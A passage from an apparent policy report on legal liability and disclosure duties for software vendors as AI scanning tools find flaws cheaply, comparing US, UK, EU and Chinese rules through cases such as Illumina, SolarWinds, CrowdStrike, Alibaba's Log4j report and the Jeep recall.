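A claim over an attack is also difficult because American courts seldom require one person to protect another from a third party's crime. The exceptions cover relationships such as landlord and tenant, and they depend heavily on what the defendant knew. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant because it had known of earlier assaults in the building and had stopped employing a doorman. Musser sees a parallel with software, since only the vendor can take many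 of the precautions. A vendor that knows attackers are using a particular flaw is much more like that landlord than a vendor with a list of unchecked bugs. The accounting firm must also prove that the attackers got in because of this flaw, rather than a stolen password or the firm's failure to install a patch.

Lawyers also disagree about whether software is a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can owe compensation to people with whom it has no contract. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of US tort law, defines a product mainly as tangible property, and courts have split over software. They apply product rules more readily when the code controls a physical device. In contract cases, courts have often treated software as goods and then enforced the limits on liability that sales law allows. Even if software counted as a product,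 the accounting firm might not recover its losses, because the economic loss rule restricts product claims as well. The firm would have to persuade a court that its lost data was damaged property.

These defences weaken when a vendor commits fraud or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). Many US states refuse to enforce some or all limits on liability in such cases. Claimants often rely on the vendor's own records to prove the misconduct.

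### How a saved AI finding becomes evidence

Suppose the vendor of the file-sharing program scans its code with an AI tool on 3 March 2026 and receives 5,000 findings. One describes the old function that answers requests without checking who sent them. An engineer opens a ticket, marks it critical and writes "looks real, fix after the autumn release". In August, attackers use the function to break into the accounting firm.

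The firm sues for gross negligence. It has not seen the ticket, so it must first persuade a judge that the facts it can allege from outside would support the claim if true. Many suits end at this stage. The vendor must preserve relevant records, including scanner output its systems would normally delete, from the moment it should expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the vendor.

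If the court allows the suit to proceed, the firm can demand the vendor's records about the function. The vendor may claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A routine engineering scan rarely qualifies, and the privilege does not protect the fact that the function lacks a check.

The vendor may next object that the scanner's report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. But the firm can use the report to show that the vendor received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct. The firm can generally use the engineer's note to prove the flaw itself, since the note is an employee's statement about their own work. The jury would then learn that the vendor had a credible warning five months before the attack.

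The strength of such evidence depends on what the vendor did with the finding.

| What the vendor's files contain | What the customer can argue | How the vendor might answer |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | A careful vendor would have scanned | Few vendors of this kind scanned old code |
| 5,000 findings that nobody read | The vendor had a warning and ignored it | Most findings were false, and nobody knew which ones mattered |
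| A ticket with an owner and a severity | The vendor knew of the flaw | Engineers were repairing worse flaws first |
| A note delaying the repair to protect a release date | The vendor knowingly left customers at risk | The delay was short and an attack seemed unlikely |

Orderly records can also help the vendor show that it ranked its repairs sensibly. Security Boulevard's opinion column *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* doubts that "We trusted the model" would satisfy a jury or a regulator if an AI system had given a low priority to the flaw behind a disaster, though the column cites no decided case. An engineer's written reason for the ranking would be a better answer.

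A vendor that does not scan for flaws also takes some legal risk. The column suggests that failing to use AI security tools may one day count as negligence, an argument with an old precedent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios. But a vendor that never scanned would mostly face a claim of ordinary negligence, and its licence and the economic loss rule protect it well against that. Vendors have weaker protection against a claim of gross negligence, which a confirmed, unrepaired flaw supports.

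Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a fix made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so a patch in September would not count against the vendor in the accounting firm's case. The rule does not protect the March finding. A vendor that scans and repairs promptly is therefore in a strong legal position, while one that expects to leave most findings unrepaired has a reason not to scan.

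### Sales to the federal government

Suppliers to the government cannot rely on ignorance in the same way. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, and private individuals, often employees, can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

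Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, settled a False Claims Act case in July 2025 for $9.8 million. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold machines with flawed software to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that Illumina lacked an adequate programme to find and fix the flaws, gave its security staff too few resources, and falsely said the software met recognised security standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who brought the suit, received $1.9 million of the settlement. No court determined whether Illumina was liable.

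Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* reports the government's position that Illumina's claims were false whether or not a breach occurred. The allegations covered the failure to look for flaws as well as the failure to repair them, so a supplier could not avoid them by scanning less. Keeping fewer records also offers limited protection, because the witness may be the manager who would have kept them. Lenore's share of the settlement, about 19 per cent, gives other insiders a reason to come forward.

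In a similar earlier settlement, Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 over video-surveillance software it had sold to federal and state agencies. An employee of a Cisco partner had reported serious flaws in the software in 2008, years before Cisco warned customers. Both sums were small for companies of this size. Illumina's revenue, for example, exceeds $4 billion a year. The Act also does not protect private buyers.

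### Statements to investors

In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

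A federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He let the SEC pursue claims about a "Security Statement" that presented the company's access controls and password policy as strong when internal communications suggested otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*. Musser notes that he rejected the wider argument that existing securities statutes impose cybersecurity requirements. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes this decision to the agency's discretion and says the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

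Industry leaders had feared that the suit would discourage security chiefs from documenting flaws, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The fear had some basis, because the SEC used internal documents as evidence that the public statement was misleading. But the claim survived because of what SolarWinds had told the public. A company can avoid a mismatch between its public statements and internal records by improving its security, saying less about it in public, or writing less down internally. Securities law does little to steer companies towards better security.

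The SEC's incident disclosure rules do not cover flaws in the products a company sells, however long the company has known about them, because the rules define an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on the company's own information systems. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to disclose such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, and the Attorney General can postpone disclosure on national security or public safety grounds.

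### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An appeals court accepted in 2015 that poor security can be an unfair practice, though Musser describes the agency's authority over security as still in doubt and its cases as sporadic. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It usually obtains an order governing the company's later conduct, and the company can face large penalties for breaking it.

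In 2016 the FTC settled with the router maker ASUS, which had advertised its routers as secure. The agency alleged that ASUS had left serious flaws unrepaired for long periods and that its update tool had sometimes shown software as current when a newer version existed. Intruders had gained access to more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. The order required ASUS to notify customers of updates and to run a security programme under independent audit for 20 years.

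In the FTC's case against another router maker, D-Link, a judge dismissed the unfairness claim in 2017 because the agency had identified no consumer whom the alleged flaws had harmed. The judge allowed the FTC to pursue claims that D-Link had deceived customers about security, and the company settled in 2019. It agreed to test its software for flaws before release, accept reports from researchers and submit to outside assessments for ten years. Those obligations resemble the Cyber Resilience Act's testing and repair duties, but the FTC has to impose them on one company at a time. After D-Link, a vendor could reasonably expect the FTC to pay less attention to an unrepaired flaw if the vendor had made no claims about security and the flaw had hurt nobody.

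### MOVEit and CrowdStrike

In May 2023, a criminal group used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software, to steal data from organisations around the world. People whose data was taken sued Progress and the organisations that used MOVEit. A federal court in Massachusetts is handling the cases together.

Several organisations that used MOVEit have agreed to pay settlements. Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary that serves healthcare providers, settled with about 1.225 million patients for $8.5 million, according to Law360's *Microsoft Unit Agrees to Pay $8.5M In MOVEIt Hack MDL* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nebraska Bank to Pay $2.4 Million to Settle MOVEit Breach Suit* (2026) reports a proposed settlement by Union Bank & Trust. Law360's *IN RE*, a page that tracks the consolidated cases, lists a $2.5 million deal in April 2026 between nearly 200,000 people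 and Bank of America and EY. Before legal fees, the Nuance settlement comes to about $7 per person and the April deal to about $12.50.

These companies did not write the faulty code, but they held the personal data, which made them easier for the people whose data had leaked to sue. Any attempt to recover the money from Progress would have to overcome its licence terms. The settlements show that the cost of a flaw can fall first on the vendor's customers, but they do not establish whether Progress is liable.

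In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its Falcon software, which crashed millions of Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove gross negligence. Delta can also pursue a claim of computer trespass, meaning unauthorised interference with its machines.

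Reuters presented the ruling as letting much of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike go ahead. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes it as a setback for Delta, because the contract will probably cap damages in the single-digit millions. That would be less than 2 per cent of the $500 million Delta sought. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, since a Georgia judge can dismiss a suit at that stage only if certain that no claim could succeed.

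Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing. A vendor that rushes out hundreds of patches for AI-discovered flaws could face the same accusation if one crashes customers' machines. Musser warns that making vendors liable for security flaws but not for other bugs would encourage such rushed patches.

### Vendors that nobody sued

These cases are a poor guide to how vendors in general behave. They mostly followed large, public failures or came to light because an insider spoke up. Court records don't show whether a vendor has faced no lawsuits because its products are secure, because its licence made a suit pointless, because it fixed its flaws silently, or because no attacker has yet found its flaws.

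Some compensation may also leave little public trace. An insurer that United Airlines is suing over the CrowdStrike outage argues that unnamed third parties have already fully compensated the airline (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). The insurer has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a large loss from a software failure was settled without a public judgment against anyone.

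Settlements and dismissals are weak evidence even about the companies involved. Illumina may have paid because it expected to lose or because a trial would have cost more than $9.8 million. The SEC's decision to drop its case against SolarWinds did not establish that the company had been secure. The number of cases also can't measure deterrence, because it leaves out vendors that avoid lawsuits by fixing their software.

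### Federal policy since 2023

In March 2023, the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* called for legislation to make vendors liable for insecure software. The proposed law would have stopped vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and given a safe harbour to those that followed secure development practices. Three years earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, had proposed liability for attacks that exploit known and unpatched flaws. Congress enacted neither proposal. Writing in late 2025, Musser saw no sign that the Trump administration was particularly interested. The administration's March 2026 cyber strategy emphasised lighter regulation.

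The Biden administration also tried voluntary commitments. In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, launched the Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies. More than 250 had signed by early 2025. Signatories pledged to show progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing default passwords and publishing a policy for receiving flaw reports. Under one goal, which addressed silent fixes, signatories would promptly publish a CVE record for every critical or high-impact flaw that required customers to install a patch, including flaws they had found themselves.

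The pledge is voluntary and not legally binding, and CISA cannot penalise a company that falls short. The FTC might bring a deception claim against a company that falsely advertised its progress, so vague progress reports could be safer than precise ones. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials most closely associated with the programme, left CISA in April 2025.

Supplier attestations had more legal force. Following a 2021 executive order, companies selling software to federal agencies had to sign a form about how they developed it. CISA published the final form in March 2024. Signatories confirmed, among other things, that the company used automated tools or comparable processes to check for flaws, had a process for dealing with them before release, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders. Anyone who knowingly signed a false form risked liability under the False Claims Act,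 so the form came close to giving federal suppliers a duty to look for flaws.

That duty has since largely disappeared. In January 2025 President Biden ordered CISA to start checking suppliers' attestations centrally, but President Trump cancelled the plan that June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement to collect the attestation forms, leaving each agency to decide whether to use them and what assurance to seek from suppliers. Suppliers remain liable for false statements about security, as Illumina's case shows, but a vendor that no longer has to make such statements is less exposed to that liability.

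Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports the views of two practitioners at a London security conference in June 2026. Michael Price of the security firm VulnCheck says that Europe tries to push responsibility towards software producers, while the US leaves more of the burden with users. He wants more regulation in the US but fears that too much would slow innovation. Andrey Lukashenkov of Vulners, a vulnerability-data company, describes an American patchwork in which buyers demand fixes, insurers price the risk and vendors respond. This pressure is probably strongest from large customers and weakest from the small organisations that run much of the old software.

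### The United Kingdom

British law offers business customers little more in tort. English courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products, covers personal injury and damage to private property but not business losses. It is unsettled whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object. The Act implemented the EU's old product liability directive, but because the UK has left the EU, Great Britain does not have to adopt the replacement.

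British contract law favours customers more than the law in most American states does. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability in its standard terms must show that the limit is reasonable. In the 1990s, English courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap in a contract between the computer company ICL and St Albans council, after an error in ICL's software led the council to set a local tax too low. Consumers have stronger rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires paid-for digital content to be of satisfactory quality and bars traders from excluding that duty.

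The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, in force since April 2024, covers consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as phones, cameras and routers. Regulations under the Act prohibit makers from giving devices a universal or easily guessed default password. Makers must also publish a contact point for flaw reports, say when the person reporting will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates, and state the minimum period for which the device will receive security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

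These rules require vendors to accept reports of flaws but not to look for flaws themselves. A maker must publish how long it will support a product, but the Act sets no minimum, and the regulations do not expressly require the maker to fix any particular flaw. If an AI tool found a serious flaw in a 2023 doorbell camera, the maker could acknowledge the report, send the promised updates and leave the flaw unfixed without breaching the three requirements. The Act does not cover most laptops and desktop computers, or business software sold on its own.

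Vendors that run systems for their customers also risk fines under UK data protection law. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million over a 2022 attack that disrupted National Health Service services. The attackers had entered the systems of its health and care subsidiary through an account without multi-factor authentication. The fine was for failing to protect personal data that Advanced held for others, so it would not have applied to a flaw in a program that customers ran on their own computers.

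For business software, the UK government relies on its *Software Security Code of Practice*, published in May 2025. Its 14 principles for vendors include finding and managing flaws in software components, supplying timely updates, telling customers about significant incidents and giving at least a year's notice before ending support. The principles cover most of a vendor's choices about a flaw, but no regulator enforces them. A hospital or council could make them binding by writing them into its contracts, and the requirement that limits on liability be reasonable would then make it harder for the vendor to disclaim liability for breaking them.

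## Duties that begin when a vendor learns of a flaw

A company that sells business software in Britain or America can confirm a serious flaw in its product and tell nobody, unless a contract requires disclosure. In the EU, it has to report the flaw only after attackers start using it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that no rule applying to vendors requires them to report a flaw merely because they know about it. Regulators can observe an attack, a disrupted service or an injury, but they cannot establish what a company's engineers knew, or when, without inspecting the company. Lawmakers therefore attach duties to events that outsiders can see, or require companies to have a procedure for handling flaws.

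Sistany, an independent researcher, counts a flaw as known once someone has confirmed it, checked that it isn't a duplicate and tied it to a particular release, so raw scanner output does not count. Engineers tend to fix the easiest flaws first, so those that remain are more often errors in a program's basic design, which take a lot of work to repair and can be valuable to an attacker.

A compliance specialist objected that vendors already have a reason to repair flaws early, since a repaired flaw will never require a 24-hour report. Sistany accepts this but replies that the incentive only changes the order of repairs, because the number of engineers and the release date stay the same. A vendor trying to avoid reports would also start with the flaws outsiders are most likely to find, which may not be the most dangerous.

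Sistany also makes the testable prediction that companies should discover fewer flaws if a law attached duties to a vendor's internal knowledge and the regulator had no independent record of that knowledge. A company could comply by searching less, and the regulator could not tell it apart from a company with better software.

China has required vendors to report unexploited flaws since 2021, and US law has for decades required makers of consumer goods and vehicles to report dangerous defects even if no one has been hurt. Sistany therefore goes too far in claiming that no regime aimed at vendors has tried a duty that begins when the vendor learns of a flaw. The EU's duty to repair flaws "without delay", which applies from December 2027, will also begin when the vendor finds a flaw.

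### China's two-day rule

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued them. Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that the Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision and MIIT has overall responsibility for flaws in network products.

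Under China's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a vendor's duties begin "upon discovering or being informed of" a flaw (translation by Mok, 2021). The vendor must check the flaw and assess the harm it could do. Within two days it must send the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology the product's name, model and version, and a description of the flaw and its likely effects. It must then repair the flaw promptly and tell users if they need to act. If the flaw is in a supplier's component, the vendor must notify the supplier at once. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* adds that companies must keep logs of received reports for at least six months.

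The two days begin even if nobody has exploited the flaw. The rule also does not specify how certain a vendor must be before the two days begin, whereas the European Commission's guidance refers to a "reasonable degree of certainty". It is therefore unclear whether the period starts when raw scanner findings arrive or only when an engineer confirms them, which the vendor could delay.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about who must report. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read the duty as covering any company doing business in China, for flaws in its own products and in those it uses. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, applies the two-day deadline to network operators, a much wider group than vendors. Independent researchers have no express duty to tell the ministry, but if they report a flaw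 to the product's maker, the maker must pass it on.

The regulation also restricts what anyone may publish. Researchers may not release details before a fix exists unless they agree on early release with the vendor and inform the authorities. They also may not exaggerate a flaw's severity, publish code that demonstrates an attack, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's vendor. Garrigues, a law firm, notes that publication during important national events needs government approval.

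Garrigues puts the maximum fine for a vendor that fails to repair or report a flaw at CNY 500,000, about $77,000 in 2021. A large company could easily afford that, but Chinese authorities can also impose penalties that matter more to a company, as they did with Alibaba within four months.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

In November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw in the Log4j logging component and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-information partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry about the flaw.

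Alibaba followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure, and the regulation allowed it to tell Apache. Its offence was not telling the ministry as well. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so on a narrow reading of the rules it was not the vendor. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude from this case that they should report flaws in anyone's software, not just their own.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the Log4j episode, worried that the sanction would discourage researchers from coordinated disclosure. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* also quotes the board's concern that the reporting law might give the Chinese government access to serious flaws before anyone had patched them. The board relied on press reports and described the sanction as "alleged", and its concern about researchers was a prediction of how they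 might react.

### What followed in China

Researchers have looked for effects of the Chinese rule in reports to foreign vendors, public databases, vendors' conduct and state hackers' activity. None of the evidence separates the rule's effects from those of other changes at the time.

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) examined whether Chinese researchers had stopped reporting flaws to foreign companies by counting the Chinese companies credited with finding flaws in patch notices from F5, VMware, Apple, Microsoft and Red Hat. It found very little change, according to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China’s vulnerability law*. That is fair evidence against a sudden collapse at those five vendors. It can't exclude a slower decline, because the study came out only a year after the rule took effect and vendors often credit a finder months after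 receiving the report. The credits also don't show whether MIIT received copies of the reports.

Other events could have changed the totals. Cary and Del Rosso note that the same research did find a marked fall in reports from Chinese firms that the US government had placed on its trade blacklist. Lawfare, summarising a report by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, writes that China's recent discovery of flaws has depended heavily on "a handful" of people. If two or three of them changed jobs, the count for a single vendor could drop without any change in the law.

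The sharpest fall appears in a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. Cary and Del Rosso report that it published a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. The timing suggests that the regulation caused the fall. The database depends on voluntary reports, and the new rule sent reports elsewhere and banned publication before a fix. The public therefore learned about fewer flaws, though researchers may have found as many as before. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that vendors of industrial equipment were not hearing about flaws that the ministry had received, because otherwise the entries should have reappeared once the vendors issued patches.

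One foreign vendor's experience fits that suspicion. The company, which was sending its own discoveries to the ministry's industrial database, told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports from the ministry in return and saw far fewer reports from China. One anonymous company's account can't establish a pattern, but it confirms that at least some foreign firms obey the rule. The ministry's membership lists also name a handful of foreign firms that submit flaws in their own products.

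Much less is known about how fully Chinese vendors comply, because the ministry does not publish the reports it receives. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Of the CVE records for Chinese firms' products from October 2025 to September 2026, 44 per cent came from VulDB, an independent organisation that issues them on behalf of researchers. Before April 2026, public records credited the vendor's own staff with 0.2 per cent of flaws in Chinese products, against 13.3 per cent at the large, mostly American firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Mosk counts only explicit credits, and Huawei rarely names anyone in its notices, so the true share of internal discoveries is probably higher.

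By Mosk's count, Chinese vendors also published more CVE records for their own products over time, averaging 39 a month in 2024 and 62 a month between April and September 2026. This rise is inconsistent with a continuing collapse in discovery. But Mosk's data start in 2024, more than two years after the regulation, and no public source shows what Chinese authorities withheld. Sistany's prediction of falling discovery therefore remains untested in the one country where a broad version of the duty exists.

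The claim that state hackers benefit is based on the documented path the reports take. MIIT must share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national incident-response centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC shares data about flaws with partner organisations, including a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

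The evidence that hackers then used the reports is weaker. In 2022, Microsoft called the regulation a "likely" cause of a rise in previously unknown flaws used by China-based groups, but Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The USCC, a US congressional commission, stated flatly in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The practice may be older than the rule. In 2017, Recorded Future, a security firm, found signs that the same ministry held serious flaws back from a different, voluntary database so that its hackers could use them first.

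Mandatory reports can therefore reach state hackers, and given its history, Chinese intelligence probably uses this path. The rise in attacks does not prove that it does, since Chinese hackers also got flaws from domestic hacking contests and from companies contracted to find them. In 2023, 151 companies supported the intelligence ministry's database, and its membership rules required them to submit a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year.

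Early reports can also help defenders. If security firms can read the ministry's database, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. The ministry's mobile app team also helps companies fix flaws. China's experience shows that a government can collect reports of unexploited flaws at scale, and that vendors outside its control may reasonably fear how else it uses them.

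### Safety reports in the United States

For decades, American product-safety law has tied companies' duties to what they know. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers and sellers to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. A company that is unsure generally has up to ten working days to investigate. The commission treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company would have learned by taking due care, which limits what a company can gain by not looking for defects.

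These reports stay mostly confidential, and a company can file one while denying that its product is defective. The civil penalty for failing to report can reach $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Individuals can also face prosecution. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of failing to promptly report that the Gree dehumidifiers their companies distributed in the US could catch fire. Prosecutors had to prove what the two executives knew and when, which Sistany thinks a regulator can't do without an inspection. In a criminal case, however, the authorities can obtain the company's documents. The fires had also given them a reason to investigate.

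A medical device manufacturer that learns of a malfunction must report it within 30 days if a recurrence could cause death or serious injury. It must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days of starting a repair or recall to reduce a risk to health. Under a 2016 policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the ten-day report for some dangerous security flaws that have not seriously hurt anyone. To qualify, the manufacturer must tell customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves within 30 days of learning of it, distribute a fix within 60 days and belong to a group that shares information about threats. This gives manufacturers less reason to avoid looking for flaws, because those that meet the conditions can skip the ten-day report.

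The FDA can also inspect manufacturers. In April 2017 it sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought the pacemaker maker St. Jude Medical. Inspectors had found that St. Jude did not properly include the findings of a 2014 outside security assessment in its own risk assessments. That August, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US, though it knew of no attacks on patients' devices.

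These laws cover physical danger, so a flaw that lets a stranger switch on a heater may qualify, but one that exposes a company's payroll does not. None of them covers general business software.

### The 2015 Jeep recall

Carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. They must also tell owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. The Jeep case tested how these duties apply when the defect is a security flaw that no criminal has exploited.

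In January 2014, an outside test for Fiat Chrysler found that the radio in some of its vehicles left a communications port open. The radio connected to the mobile phone network, so the port accepted commands from strangers. Later that year, two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, began sharing their own findings with the company. On 21 July 2015, *Wired* reported that the two had cut power to a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway from miles away while one of its reporters was driving.

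Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles three days later. Sprint, the mobile operator, had already blocked access to the port through its network, and Fiat Chrysler sent owners a USB stick with new software. The company said that it had found no defect and was acting out of caution. It knew of no attack beyond the demonstration.

About 18 months passed between the first test and the recall. Fiat Chrysler had known about the open port since the test, but the five-day reporting period starts when the carmaker determines that a safety defect exists, and the company had not done so. Federal courts have held since the 1980s that the duty to report also begins when a carmaker should have determined that a defect existed, so NHTSA could have argued that Fiat Chrysler reported late. In the week of the recall, the company agreed to a penalty of up to $105 million, but for mishandling 23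 other recalls.

An article did far more than U.S. law to prompt the recall. Once the recall began, however, the law covered every affected vehicle already on the road, whereas the EU's repair duties will not apply to most products sold before December 2027. U.S. law also requires a carmaker to give NHTSA a chronology of how it identified a defect, which is how the January 2014 test became public. NHTSA then began checking whether Harman, which made the radio, had sold similar ones to other carmakers.

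In 2016 NHTSA told the industry that the agency could treat a security flaw that exposes a vehicle's critical systems to remote attack as a safety defect, even if nobody has been hurt. A carmaker whose AI tool found the Jeep flaw today would have a much weaker argument for waiting. But it would still control the internal meeting where its engineers decide whether a flaw is a defect.

### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

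A binding operational directive is a compulsory order from CISA to other civilian agencies of the US government. Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets how quickly they must repair flaws in the systems they run. According to CISA (2026), it prioritises rapid repair of high-risk flaws and defers action on the rest. It replaced a 2021 directive. Under the earlier directive, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies generally had 14 days to repair a flaw newly listed in the KEV catalogue, CISA's public list of exploited flaws.

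Agencies must now answer four questions about each flaw: whether the affected machine is reachable from the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of an attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control. Agencies have to work out the first answer themselves, but CISA publishes the other three for many flaws. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to four possible deadlines.

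| Deadline | Examples of flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days | In the KEV catalogue and gives total control; the agency must also look for signs of a break-in |
| 3 days | Not in the catalogue, but on an internet-facing machine, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several dangerous ones outside it |
| 60 days | On an internal machine, automatable, gives partial control |
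| Next scheduled major upgrade | Meets none of the four criteria |

IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that CISA's deadlines are set in calendar days, so weekends count. They apply from 7 December 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, about 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

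The period starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, or when the agency identifies the flaw on one of its machines and updates the dashboard that CISA monitors, whichever comes first. Suppose a vendor publishes a flaw in its file-sharing program on Monday, 4 January 2027. An agency runs the program on an internet-facing server, and an attacker could automate an attack and take total control. If the agency's scanner finds the flaw on Wednesday, the agency has until Saturday. Taking the server off the internet would give it longer. If CISA then added the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline would tighten again and the agency would have to check for a break-in.

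Sistany thinks the dashboard makes the duty enforceable. An earlier directive required agencies to scan their systems and report the results automatically, so an agency that stopped scanning would leave a visible gap in its data. An agency that can't report automatically must file by hand every two weeks. It must also tell CISA every seven days which machines are reachable from outside.

The record is less independent than Sistany suggests. IANS Research warns that the dashboard is only as reliable as the agencies' updates, and that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan them from outside. The directive orders them to lift the blocks immediately. Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had scored only 45.8 per cent of CVE records on the criteria that determine the deadlines, leaving agencies to judge the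 others. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells scores to fill that gap.

A more basic difference limits what we can learn about vendors from the directive. When an agency "identifies" a flaw, its scanner usually recognises a product version that a public record already lists as faulty. A flaw that a vendor discovers internally is not yet in any public record. CISA can check an agency's scan against the public list, but a regulator would need access to a vendor's code or bug tracker to check what the vendor had found. Sistany suggests auditors, certification schemes, escrowed statements or contract terms as ways to create a record of such discoveries.

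The directive does not bind vendors. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. The guidance therefore does not help an agency when a vendor has confirmed a flaw but not patched it. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that agencies must review their contracts for changes needed to comply, and this may eventually extend the deadlines to suppliers.

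The change is already happening for cloud services. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make new rules on finding, repairing and reporting flaws compulsory in June 2027, but FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 because of the directive. Providers must assume that an attacker could automate the use of a flaw unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP will allow a grace period under a corrective plan and then, after 7 March 2027, revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. Losing federal customers is a heavier penalty than agencies face under the directive. CISA can't fine an agency, and SecurityWeek notes that the earlier directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines.

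### One flaw under each rule

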